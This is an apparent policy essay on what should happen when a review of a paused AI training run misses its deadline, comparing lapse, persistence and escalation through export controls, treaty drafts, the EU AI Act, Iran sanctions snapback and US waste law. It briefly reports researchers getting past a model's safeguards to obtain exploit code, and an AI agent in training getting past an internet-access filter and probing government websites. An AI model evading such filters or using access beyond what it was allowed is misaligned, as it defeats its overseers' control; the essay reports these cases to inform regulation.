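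The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an "is informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department tells a single company that it needs a licence to export a particular item. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the letter reached Anthropic on 12 June, three days after the models' release. It relied on a regulation about goods that foreign military intelligence might use and on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, but it set no end date. The licence requirement was to last until the department sent another letter revising or rescinding it. This default probably arose because export letters usually work this way, not because anyone had considered what suits an AI model.

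The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes how much this mattered. In the company's tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it still trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers), which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also leads to more refusals of harmless coding requests.

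The 26 June letter that restored Mythos 5 to trusted partners did not address exemptions for Fable 5, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the final letter, dated 30 June, cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. The letter also cited Anthropic's promises to detect and report security risks, agree on release protocols with the government and disclose malicious use. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

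Outside pressure may have helped get the restrictions lifted. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift them. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that several outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and to fear that foreign rivals would gain ground, but treats this as analysis, not an official explanation.

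Supporters of persistence could cite these 18 days in support of their view. The developer had a strong reason to answer the concern and did so, and the government let the model return. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had written that the administration wanted this "to happen as soon as possible" (quoted in InfoQ, 2026). But Fable 5 was a released product, and its customers noticed at once that it was gone. Few outsiders would miss a half-trained model, so an official who left a training run stopped for a year might hear complaints only from its developer.

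Critics of the order focused on how the government made it. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes an ad hoc response under legal powers not designed for AI, with "no due process for the affected company", and argues that Congress should legislate even if the order was justified. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House hearing that the order had not been reviewed by other agencies and did not need to be (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

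A persistent pause could meet these objections if the authority had to give notice, reasons and a hearing. But the objections are more pressing when a pause persists than when it lapses, because a company that gets no hearing cannot count on the order expiring. The courts would have been little help in this case, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the general statute under which companies challenge federal agencies, leaving mainly constitutional claims.

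### Pauses that wait for a law or an agency

Some American proposals contain no review deadline. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 25 March 2026, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws that meet a list of conditions, including one that expressly ends the moratorium. The conditions include federal approval of AI products before release, policies against job losses from AI, and data centres that do not raise consumers' electricity bills. The bill went to the Senate commerce committee.

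Under the moratorium bill, the pause would continue until Congress passed a law to end it, and either chamber could prevent that by doing nothing. With fentanyl-related substances, by contrast, supporters of the temporary ban had to pass a new law each time it was about to expire. The bill's conditions for ending the moratorium would not bind a later Congress, which could repeal the statute whether or not data centres had become cheaper for consumers. The industry objects to the moratorium's length as well as its principle. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a trade group, the Data Center Coalition, which predicts the loss of hundreds of thousands of jobs.

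*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar of the bill they sponsor, describes a second proposal. The bill would prohibit superintelligent systems and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set rules and a process for reviewing models. The pause would then end whether or not anyone had shown that a particular model was safe. The summary gives no date by which the agency must be ready, so a Congress that disliked the agency could prolong the pause by refusing to fund it.

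PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, acknowledges more openly that a pause lasting until it is lifted could become permanent. It wants an international agency to approve large training runs and to allow general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, only if their safety can be guaranteed. It adds that making such systems safe may be impossible, in which case nobody should ever train them.

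### Who can lift a pause under the draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 computing operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who must be physically present at the training site. Either country's inspectors can withhold approval, and the article on training sets no deadline for their decision, so a run cannot start while they stay silent. The related draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats silence as approval instead.

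Once a run is under way, the treaty's technical agency, the Coalition Technical Body, can pause it until the agency deems it safe, as in the related draft. The agency can also pause a whole class of runs at once. If a country finds a run on its territory that exceeds the limits, it must halt the run, which may resume only with the agency's approval.

The voting rules weaken these pauses. The United States and China, at first the only members of the Executive Council, can each veto the agency's decisions. Read literally, this veto covers decisions to pause a run as well as decisions to let one restart. Each country could therefore cancel a pause on a run in its own territory and block the restart of a run in the other's. A developer in any other country would need the agency's consent to restart, which either member could veto. The drafters could stop the two countries from cancelling pauses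 on their own runs by barring a member from vetoing a pause in its own territory.

Like the related draft, this one lets emergency changes to its limits lapse. Perhaps it treats them differently from pauses because a new limit binds every developer in the world, whereas a pause may affect only one.

Leaving a pause in place would also cost less under this treaty than in the invented case. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, could complete the largest permitted run in about two years, so pausing such a run would waste far less than $5 million a day. The treaty's heavy burden is its general ban on larger runs, which has no end date. The treaty has unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that nobody knows how hard it will be to make superintelligence safe. Leaders who have prepared for a long halt can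 shorten it later.

### A pause that the developer can end

OpenAI imposed an open-ended pause on itself in September 2026. It stopped training, testing and running its most capable models wherever they could use outside tools, and said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed U.S. government websites.

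This pause had no end date and depended on a judgement about safety, as this view requires. But OpenAI made that judgement itself and paid for the delay, so it could restart on any day without persuading anyone else. There was no outside reviewer, so no review deadline could be missed. The main advantage of such a pause over a government order is that it can start within hours. But it does not protect outsiders if a developer under commercial pressure becomes confident too soon, which is the case they would worry about most.

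### Pauses that nobody chose to make permanent

One serious objection to persistence is that a temporary order can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Under FDA rules, for example, if all the trials under an application stay on hold for a year or more, the agency may move the application to inactive status without having to find that the drug is dangerous.

The EU had a similar pause on genetically modified crops. In June 1999 five EU governments declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The EU never adopted a formal ban, but it approved no new genetically modified product until May 2004. Some companies waited years without receiving either a permit or a refusal.

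An unconfirmed AI pause could drift in the same way. In the invented case, if none of the five members who voted to confirm the order changes their mind, the run stays stopped, though the panel has never found it dangerous. The developer would probably give up long before the panel did. Idle hardware would cost it 1.8 billion dollars a year, so it would move its chips to another project, and the unfinished model would soon be out of date.

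The law usually treats a missed decision deadline as a refusal, known as a deemed refusal. In England, a local council normally has eight weeks to decide an ordinary planning application and 13 weeks for a major development. If it misses the date, the applicant may appeal to the Secretary of State as though the council had refused. An inspector then usually decides the application afresh, so the case can proceed without the council's reasons, but the applicant may not build in the meantime.

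Canada applies the idea to requests for government records. An institution normally has 30 days to answer a request, and the Access to Information Act treats a late answer as a refusal. The person who asked can then complain to the Information Commissioner and afterwards go to the Federal Court. Institutions may extend the deadline, and the Department of National Defence once gave itself 1,110 days to answer one request. In 2015 the Federal Court of Appeal held in that case that an unreasonable extension also counts as a refusal, so a court can review it. Without a ruling like this, a reviewer could avoid a deemed refusal by extending its own deadline.

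Deemed refusal avoids the problem that Verizon's competitors faced in 2007, when a deadlock left the court with no order to review. It also keeps the run stopped during the appeal. Its main weakness is that appeals take time. If the appeal in the invented case took six months, the developer would lose about another 900 million dollars. An appeal body for AI would need its own deadline, and the drafters would also have to decide what happens if it is missed.

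The appeal body must also be able to answer the question. An English planning inspector can visit the site and read the plans, but a judge who takes over a deadlocked AI review has only the same incomplete evidence that divided the panel, and may have less technical knowledge. The judge might do better to order the panel to decide by a fixed date, or to narrow the pause, than to rule on whether the model is safe.

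### Would an international regime have a court?

Deemed refusal works in England and Canada because there is a body to hear the appeal. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides no court. A country with a complaint first writes to the country concerned, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that fails, the complaining country can go to the Executive Council, which can act only if both the United States and China agree. The procedure is designed for disputes between countries, and it fits badly when the complaint is that the technical agency has not answered. Scher and colleagues modelled this article partly on the Chemical Weapons Convention but left out its provision for referring disputes to the International Court of Justice. A developer could not bring a case there anyway, since only states can be parties.

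International tribunals can rule on a government's failure to decide if a treaty requires timely decisions and gives the tribunal power to enforce that duty. In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization about Europe's halt on approving genetically modified crops. In September 2006 a panel found that the EU had broken its duty under trade rules to complete approval procedures without "undue delay". But the ruling came more than three years after the complaint and two years after approvals had resumed, which would be far too slow for a training run.

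EU law provides a closer parallel in its remedy for inaction by EU institutions. A company can call on the European Commission to act, then sue if the Commission has not taken a position within two months. The court can declare the inaction unlawful, but the Commission still has to make the decision. If the Commission restricted a general-purpose model under the AI Act and then ignored a request to lift the restriction, the developer could try this route.

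The nearest global example is in seabed mining. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, companies with contracts to explore the deep seabed can bring certain disputes with the International Seabed Authority before a special chamber of judges, which may not replace the Authority's discretion with its own. A similar chamber in an AI treaty would let a developer complain that the reviewers had missed their deadline, without asking judges to decide whether its model was safe. The United States has never joined the seabed convention, and both it and China would have to consent to an AI regime before such a chamber could hear cases about the training runs that matter most.

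## The view that silence should confirm the halt

Escalation turns an unreviewed pause into a confirmed halt, which legally settles whether the run is dangerous, a question that persistence leaves open. No published proposal for AI seems to defend this default. The closest is *Article IV* of the If Anyone Builds It draft, which keeps an oversized run halted until the agency approves a restart, but there the run's size is already a breach. The case for escalation therefore has to draw on other fields and one article of the EU AI Act.

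The argument depends on who has to act. In the invented case, the vote to confirm the pause falls one short, and under lapse the run can continue. Under escalation, the four members who did not vote to confirm gain nothing by withholding their votes. If they want the run to continue, they need six votes to lift the pause by day 30, so all four must attend and persuade two more members. The developer holds most of the evidence and has to help them, since six members are unlikely to vote to lift the pause on little evidence.

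Confirming the halt automatically, rather than letting the provisional pause continue, also gives other governments a legal result to act on, which could matter in an international regime. A confirmed halt might oblige every member state to refuse the developer chips and computing time, while an unreviewed pause might bind only the country where the run is taking place.

The weakness of escalation is that it moves the blocking minority's power from opponents of the halt to its supporters. Suppose the vote had gone the opposite way, with five members for lifting the pause, three for confirming it and one absent. The halt would then be confirmed against the wishes of most of the panel. Defenders of escalation have to argue that this mistake does less harm than the one lapse allows, and that an unreviewed suspicion deserves the legal force of a finding.

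### One objection is enough in Europe

*Article 79* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, gives legal force to silence about AI systems on the European market. If a national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules in its country, has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it evaluates the system. If it finds a breach of the Act, it orders the company to correct the fault or withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company does not comply, the authority takes provisional measures, such as a ban on its national market, and sends the details and the company's arguments to the Commission and the other member states.

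If none of them objects within three months of receiving the notice, the measure "shall be deemed justified", and authorities in the other countries must restrict the system too. The period falls to 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's prohibitions, such as the ban on social scoring. The company keeps its rights under the EU's general market surveillance regulation, including the rights to a statement of reasons and a hearing. Under Article 66 of the GDPR, by contrast, a provisional measure expires if no further decision is made.

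This rule supports escalation less than it first seems to. Before the objection period starts, one authority has already completed an evaluation and found a breach, whereas a provisional AI pause rests on a warning sign. A single objection also stops the measure from counting as justified. The three votes to lift the pause in the invented case would amount to three objections, so the silence rule would not apply. The dispute would go to the Commission, which under Article 81 must consult the authority and the company and decide within six months, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. The article neither suspends the national ban in the meantime nor sets an outcome if the Commission is late, so a disputed measure stays in force in one country and does not extend to others.

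Silence from an authority that received the file and could have objected is some evidence that the measure is sound. If each of the other 26 national authorities has only a 5% chance of reading a notice closely, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one does is still about 74%. A company with customers in several countries can also ask a friendly government to object. Silence from a panel that never reached a quorum is not evidence of this kind, because nobody examined the run and the panel would have been just as silent about a harmless one. A rule that treats both kinds of silence alike would give a boycott the same weight as consent.

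The 2026 amendments left Article 79(8) alone. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the European Union adopted in July, changes Articles 77 and 95 and nothing in between. It does change what the silence rule covers:

- Two new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both fall under the 30-day period.
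- Most duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, so national authorities have fewer breaches to act on before then.
- The AI Office, a part of the Commission, now has exclusive power over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities can no longer use Article 79 against them.

The last change removes the largest AI developers' products from the rule. The AI Office must send a company its preliminary findings and then adopt a decision, so its silence does not confirm a halt. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to step in, and the Office must answer within four months, but the regulation sets no consequence for a late answer.

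### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran includes a stronger version of the rule. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and the UN Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231*, 2015). Western governments expected Russia or China to veto new sanctions if Iran broke its promises, so the resolution reverses the question on which the Council votes. This procedure is known as snapback.

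Once a state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it considers significant non-performance, the Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that continues the sanctions relief. Any member may propose one, and if nobody has done so after ten days, the Council's president must. The resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. If it isn't adopted, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day, whether the resolution was voted down, vetoed by a single permanent member, or never put to a vote.

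In August 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, the United States tried to trigger the automatic return of UN sanctions. Most Security Council members replied that it was no longer a participant in the deal, and the Council's president took no action. *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) records the attempt as a failure. Even an automatic rule depends on agreement that someone has validly started the countdown.

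France, Germany and the United Kingdom again started the process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief, with four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, until 18 April 2026, which failed by the same count. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025) contains the text of that proposal. The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September.

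The strict default decided the outcome, because Russia and China would presumably have vetoed an ordinary resolution to reimpose the sanctions. It did not override a majority in this case, since nine members voted against the relief.

Russia and China have never accepted the result. They say that the three European states had no valid right to trigger the procedure, and that Resolution 2231 and the sanctions both ended permanently on 18 October 2025. The *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* from Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council, describes the opposing view that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions have expired. Iran International reported that Iran told the UN on 18 October 2025 that it would stop carrying out its remaining commitments.

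The dispute then spread to the bodies that monitor the sanctions. Council members could not agree on committee chairs in 2026, which left the Iran committee unable to work. In April Russia and China rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). On 17 September they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, which had 11 votes in favour. The United States has since sought a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). In November the G7 governments said they would keep applying the sanctions (Sputnik, *G7 Countries Call on Iran to Resume Cooperation With IAEA*, 2026).

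The drafters had removed the veto from the decision to restore sanctions but kept it for monitoring them. An AI treaty could repeat the mistake if silence confirmed a halt but the inspectors needed a new vote each year to keep working. A standing mandate and budget, which members would have to vote to end, would avoid this.

Supporters of escalation can cite the same events. Russia and China kept the expert panel from forming by rejecting its candidates. If an AI review panel could be blocked in the same way, and unconfirmed pauses lapsed, a government could let its own developer's run resume by blocking the panel.

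Critics can object that a strict default has little effect if powerful states ignore it, but states also defy measures that the Council adopted by ordinary vote. Russia ended UN expert monitoring of the North Korea sanctions with a veto in March 2024, and Britain accuses Russia of receiving North Korean missiles. Governments that accept the Iran sanctions can at least freeze assets and refuse arms deals without Russia's consent.

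An AI halt is harder to enforce this way because it stops a run only if the government hosting the computers obeys. Other countries could withhold chips or impose penalties, but a developer that already has its hardware might finish the run first. The Iranian case can't show how well such pressure works on its own, because American and Israeli strikes hit Iran's nuclear sites three months before the sanctions returned, and a wider war followed in 2026. Grossi, the head of the UN's nuclear agency, told the Council in October that inspectors still could not verify Iran's 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026).

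### The landfill ban of 1984

The United States has tried a strict default on a domestic regulator. By 1984 Congress had lost patience with the EPA's slow progress on hazardous waste. *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*, signed on 8 November that year, set dates on which land disposal of untreated hazardous waste would automatically become illegal, bans that lawyers called "hammers". The EPA could keep disposal legal by issuing treatment standards before each date. The standards had to substantially reduce the waste's toxicity or mobility, according to the EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*.

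| Group of wastes | Date of the ban | Publication of the EPA's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | 7 November 1986 |
| "California list", including liquids with cyanides or toxic metals | 8 July 1987 | 8 July 1987 |
| First third of the remaining listed wastes | 8 August 1988 | 17 August 1988 |
| Second third | 8 June 1989 | 23 June 1989 |
| Final third | 8 May 1990 | 1 June 1990 |

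The EPA largely met the dates. It published the last three rules between nine and 24 days late but made them effective from the statutory dates. The 1988 rule left some wastes without standards. For wastes in the first two thirds, Congress had provided a weaker sanction, the "soft hammer". Companies could still put these wastes in a landfill or surface pond if the site met the newest technical requirements and they certified that no practical treatment was available. A full ban would follow in May 1990 for any waste still without standards. The EPA could also postpone a ban for up to two years where the country lacked treatment capacity, and it did so for some wastes.

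The same law gave the EPA six months to decide on land disposal of wastes it listed as hazardous after 1984, but no ban followed if the agency was late. It missed many of these deadlines, an environmental group sued, and the EPA worked through the backlog during the 1990s. The two groups of wastes differed in other ways too, so this is not a controlled comparison. But the agency, the statute and the type of decision were the same, and the EPA was much more punctual when missing a deadline would trigger a ban.

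The hammer probably worked because it gave companies that usually fight new rules a reason to want one. Without the rule, they could not use their landfills. An AI developer facing a confirmed halt would have a similar reason to want a decision. But the EPA was a single agency that could end the threat by finishing its work, while a panel reviewing an AI pause may work just as hard and still disagree about the evidence.

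A regulator desperate to avoid a ban may also issue a poor rule to meet the deadline. In 1992, in *Chemical Waste Management v. EPA*, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down part of the 1990 rule. The rule had let companies remove the property that made some ignitable and corrosive wastes hazardous, for instance by dilution, without necessarily treating the toxic substances in them. Haste may not have caused this flaw, because the EPA defended the rule as a correct reading of the statute. Researchers have raised a similar worry about drug approvals made just before a deadline.

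The corresponding risk for AI is that a panel lifts a pause on day 29 with weak conditions because its members think a confirmed halt would be excessive. Defenders can reply that the court could at least correct a flawed rule, whereas untreated waste would have kept going into the ground without one. This reply is less convincing for a training run, which may finish before any court rules. The soft hammer is a better remedy. A missed AI deadline could first bring a partial restriction, such as a cap on further computation, and a full halt only some months later, so reviewers would feel less pressure to approve something in a hurry.

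### Twelve hours to stop an inspection

Inaction has a milder result under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under Article IX, a member state that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection, which sends international inspectors to a site at short notice for up to 84 hours. The 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. *Executive Council*, a page by the OPCW, which runs the convention, gives the threshold as a three-quarter majority. The treaty requires three quarters of all members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, and absences and abstentions count in favour of the inspection. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

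An accused state with ten firm allies on the Council still cannot block the inspectors. Under a similar rule for AI, if a panel missed its deadline, the developer would have to give outside testers access to the partly trained model, and the pause would last until they reported. This would work better than confirming the halt when the panel lacks evidence, but it would not resolve a disagreement over how much risk to accept.

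In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, silence can block a challenge inspection. The treaty's Executive Council approves these inspections by unanimous consensus, according to MIRI's *Summary*, so the United States or China could prevent one on its own soil by withholding its vote.

The convention's voting rule has never faced a real dispute, because no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. Governments may fear retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing. A strict default also has no effect if nobody is willing to make the first accusation, so an AI pause would need an authority ready to order it.

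### Can a halt stand without a finding?

A developer could fairly complain that escalation punishes it for the panel's failure. A court would also struggle to review a halt if the panel had given no reasons for it. The rules above partly avoid this complaint because each either rests on an earlier decision or has a modest effect.

| Rule | What stops the strict result | Earlier decision behind it | Result of inaction |
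|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 79(8) | One objection | A national authority found a breach | The national measure counts as justified and spreads |
| Resolution 2231 | Nine votes and no veto | The Council had voted for the sanctions between 2006 and 2010 | The old sanctions return |
| 1984 waste law | A treatment standard from the EPA | Congress had judged land disposal the least favoured method | The ban takes effect |
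| Chemical weapons treaty | Three quarters of the Council | None, only a state's request | An inspection takes place |

Defenders can answer that lawmakers who adopt escalation make the missing decision in advance. They decide that an unresolved warning about a powerful model is reason enough to stop it, just as Congress decided that untreated waste should stay out of the ground unless the EPA set standards. Members of a treaty would have agreed to that rule before anyone knew whose run it would stop. But Russia and China voted for Resolution 2231 in 2015 and still did not accept its effect ten years later. Congress also knew a good deal about what leaking landfills do to groundwater, whereas no one knows how often a warning sign in training points to a real danger.

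Drafters could meet much of the complaint by letting silence confirm only a completed written finding. The authority would have to finish it, with its evidence and the developer's reply, well before the review deadline. If every panel member had received the finding and none objected, the halt would become final. Recorded votes against the halt would leave the pause in place and send the case to a higher body, as an objection does under the AI Act. The pause would also continue if too few members had taken their seats for the panel to meet, since nobody would have had a proper chance to object. This rule would apply to far fewer cases than full escalation, and the vote in the invented case would not confirm the halt.

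A halt that arose from silence should also be easier to undo than one that a panel voted for. The Iran sanctions show the danger of making it hard, because lifting them now requires a new resolution, which any one of France, Britain or the United States could veto. In the invented case, the panel's usual rule would require six votes to end a halt it had never voted to impose. Lowering the threshold to five would let a simple majority of the nine members end it.

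## Who must prove what when the clock runs out

The hypothetical panel split five to three because its members disagreed about the danger. The rule requiring six votes then determined who bore the consequences of that disagreement. Lawyers treat this as a question of the burden of proof, a term that covers two separate duties.

A party with the duty to produce evidence must offer some relevant evidence, and loses immediately if it offers none. A party with the duty to persuade loses if the decision-maker is still undecided after hearing everything. The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be before ruling for that party. In most American civil cases, a claim must be more likely true than false, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

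In *Director v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether "burden of proof" in the Administrative Procedure Act meant the duty to persuade or only the duty to produce evidence. The Act puts that burden on whoever proposes an order. The Labor Department had been awarding benefits to sick coal miners under a "true doubt" rule, which let a miner win if the evidence was evenly balanced. The Court held that the burden was the duty to persuade and rejected the department's rule, so miners would now lose when the evidence was balanced. An authority that wanted to stop a training run would lose in the same circumstances. But the Act's rule covers only formal hearings, and Congress can write a different one into any statute.

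### How the five-to-three vote comes out

Every default puts the risk of an undecided case on someone. If the pause lapses, the authority has the duty to persuade, and it loses because it convinced only five members. If the pause persists, the duty falls on the developer, which convinced only three. If the pause escalates, the duty also falls on the developer, which must then overturn a finding as well as an order.

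The law on burdens of proof assumes that the decider has weighed the evidence and is still in doubt, but a panel without a quorum has not reached that point. A drafter could reasonably treat the two cases differently, for instance by extending the deadline once if the panel could not meet and applying the default only after it has voted.

The standard of proof may matter more than either duty. Suppose all eight voting members think there is a 20% chance that the run is dangerous. If the law requires them to find that danger is more likely than not, none of them will vote to confirm the pause. If it requires only reasonable suspicion, all eight may vote to confirm it on the same evidence.

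The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary of Commerce to show "adequate evidence" for a provisional order, which seems to be a low standard. In federal contracting, officials can suspend a company on adequate evidence of fraud. The phrase there means enough information to support a reasonable belief, and courts have compared it to the probable cause police need for an arrest. If judges read the bill the same way, the Secretary could justify an order on evidence that would lose an ordinary civil case.

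### What each mistake would cost

A panel that can't establish by the deadline whether a run is dangerous can still compare the harm of wrongly resuming it with the harm of wrongly keeping it paused. Let p be the chance that the run is dangerous, H the harm if a dangerous run resumes, D the daily loss from pausing a safe run, and T the number of further days until a decision.

- If the run resumes, the expected cost is p × H.
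- If the pause continues, the expected cost is (1 − p) × D × T, because the idle days are wasted only if the run was safe.

Resuming has the lower expected loss when pH is less than (1 − p)DT, which is the same as p being less than DT / (DT + H).

In the invented case, the pause costs $5 million a day (D), so another 60 days of review (T) would cost $300 million. If a dangerous run would do $3 billion of harm (H), the threshold is 300 / 3,300, or about 9.1%. For $100 billion of harm, it is about 0.3%. Dividing DT by H is quicker and nearly as accurate when the harm is much larger than the cost of the pause, but it overstates the threshold when the two are closer. For a 30-day wait and $1 billion of harm, it gives 15% instead of 13%.

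This is hard to reconcile with the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not". That standard sets the threshold at 50%, which is right only when H equals DT, meaning here that a dangerous run would do $300 million of harm. If the feared harm is $100 billion, a panel using the civil standard will release runs whose chance of being dangerous is more than 100 times the right threshold.

The rule's most important assumption is that further review will get the answer right. If the review would catch only a share q of dangerous runs and clear the rest, the threshold becomes DT / (DT + qH). With $3 billion at stake, it rises to about 17% if the review catches half of the dangerous runs and to 50% if it catches one in ten. If the review would catch none, waiting gains nothing and the run should resume however dangerous it looks, unless somebody is ready to stop it for good.

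The rule also assumes that resuming a dangerous run causes the full harm. If the authority could watch the restarted run and stop it again in time, the expected harm from resuming would be less than pH and the threshold would be higher. D covers only the developer's losses, not those of customers who wait longer for a useful model, or any advantage to a less careful rival. Under the rule, $100 billion of harm counts as exactly 100 times worse than $1 billion. Many people would give a catastrophe more weight than that, which would lower the threshold.

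Nobody can measure p for an unfinished model, but the panel doesn't need an exact figure. If some members estimate 5% and others 30%, both estimates are still far above 0.3%. The estimate of H is easier to abuse, because an authority that wants to keep a pause can always describe a worse disaster. Legislators could limit this by setting H in advance for each type of danger, for example with a higher figure for help in making biological weapons than for help with fraud.

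### A longer wait favours release

As T grows, the cost of pausing a safe run grows with it, and so does the threshold below which the run should resume.

| Further days until a decision | Cost of pausing a safe run | Threshold if H is $3 billion | Threshold if H is $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $150 million | 4.8% | 0.15% |
| 60 | $300 million | 9.1% | 0.3% |
| 180 | $900 million | 23% | 0.9% |
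| 365 | $1.8 billion | 38% | 1.8% |

If a run has a 20% chance of being dangerous and $3 billion is at stake, the pause is worth continuing as long as a decision will come within 150 days. If $100 billion is at stake, that limit rises to 5,000 days, or more than 13 years. For the worst dangers, the cost of idle hardware is therefore almost never a reason to let the run restart, though a useless review may be one.

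T counts only the days still to come. By day 31 the developer has lost $150 million whatever the panel does, so that loss should not affect the choice. The time already passed still helps in estimating T. A panel that has missed one deadline will probably need longer than its members first thought, and if it is deadlocked with no further tests planned, it may never reach a decision.

These calculations support a default that changes with time. When the panel first misses its deadline, the pause could continue for, say, 60 days while the panel lists the tests that might change a vote and has them run. The pause would then lapse unless the authority had persuaded the panel again. The law could allow a much longer first period for the most serious dangers. A simple majority should be enough for the 60-day extension, as it is for urgent decisions under Article 66 of the GDPR, because members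 would be deciding only that the risk justifies a short wait.

In American immigration law, the burden of proof can shift to the government as time passes. The government may detain a foreigner it has ordered to leave while it arranges the removal, but sometimes no other country will accept the person. In *Zadvydas v. Davis* (2001), the Supreme Court treated detention of up to six months as presumptively reasonable. After that, if the detainee gives good reason to believe that removal is not likely in the reasonably foreseeable future, the government must rebut this with evidence or release the person. The longer the detention has lasted, the sooner removal must be expected. The Court was protecting personal liberty, which deserves more protection than an AI developer's schedule, but the detainees could also be dangerous to others.

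If the pause will lapse on day 90 whatever happens, the developer can withhold its evidence and wait. The date should therefore depend on the developer's conduct.

### Ayres and Gertner on the better-informed party

In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), the law professor Ian Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes fill a gap in a contract with a term that one party dislikes, so that this party will speak up to avoid it. They called such a rule a penalty default. The usual answer was to supply the term that most parties would have chosen.

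Ayres and Gertner's best-known example is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case of 1854. A mill in Gloucester stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft to the engineers who would make a new one. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits, because it believed the carrier had not known that the mill had stopped. Under this rule, a miller can recover an unusual loss only if he mentions it beforehand. Ayres and Gertner argue that the rule works because the miller knows what a delay would cost him and the carrier does not. The rule gives the miller a reason to tell the carrier, who can then take more care and charge more.

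Like the miller, a developer knows far more about the run than the panel does. If the pause lapses by default, a developer with worrying evidence benefits from handing over little, because a panel short of evidence may not find the six votes needed to confirm the pause. If the pause instead persists by default, each day of withholding evidence costs the developer another $5 million, so a developer with favorable evidence will want the panel to see it.

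The analogy fails in two places. First, the miller can protect himself with one sentence to the carrier, whereas a developer can disclose everything and still depend on a divided panel. A developer has less reason to disclose anything if the pause will continue regardless. Second, later writers on contract law have shown that a well-informed party may keep quiet even when the default is against it. A miller with a great deal at stake may pay the ordinary price and risk delay rather than reveal his position and pay more. Similarly, a developer may pay for idle chips rather than disclose if its logs are worse than the authority suspects, or if it fears a leak of its training methods to a rival.

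Drafters could address the first problem by dividing the burden of proof. The developer would have to produce a listed set of evidence, such as the logs, its internal test results and secure access to the half-trained model, and the pause would continue until it did. A fixed period would then begin, and the pause would lapse at its end unless the authority had persuaded the panel. With a 60-day period, a developer that completed its file on day 10 would have an answer or a restart by day 70. If it took until day 40, the extra month would cost it $150 million.

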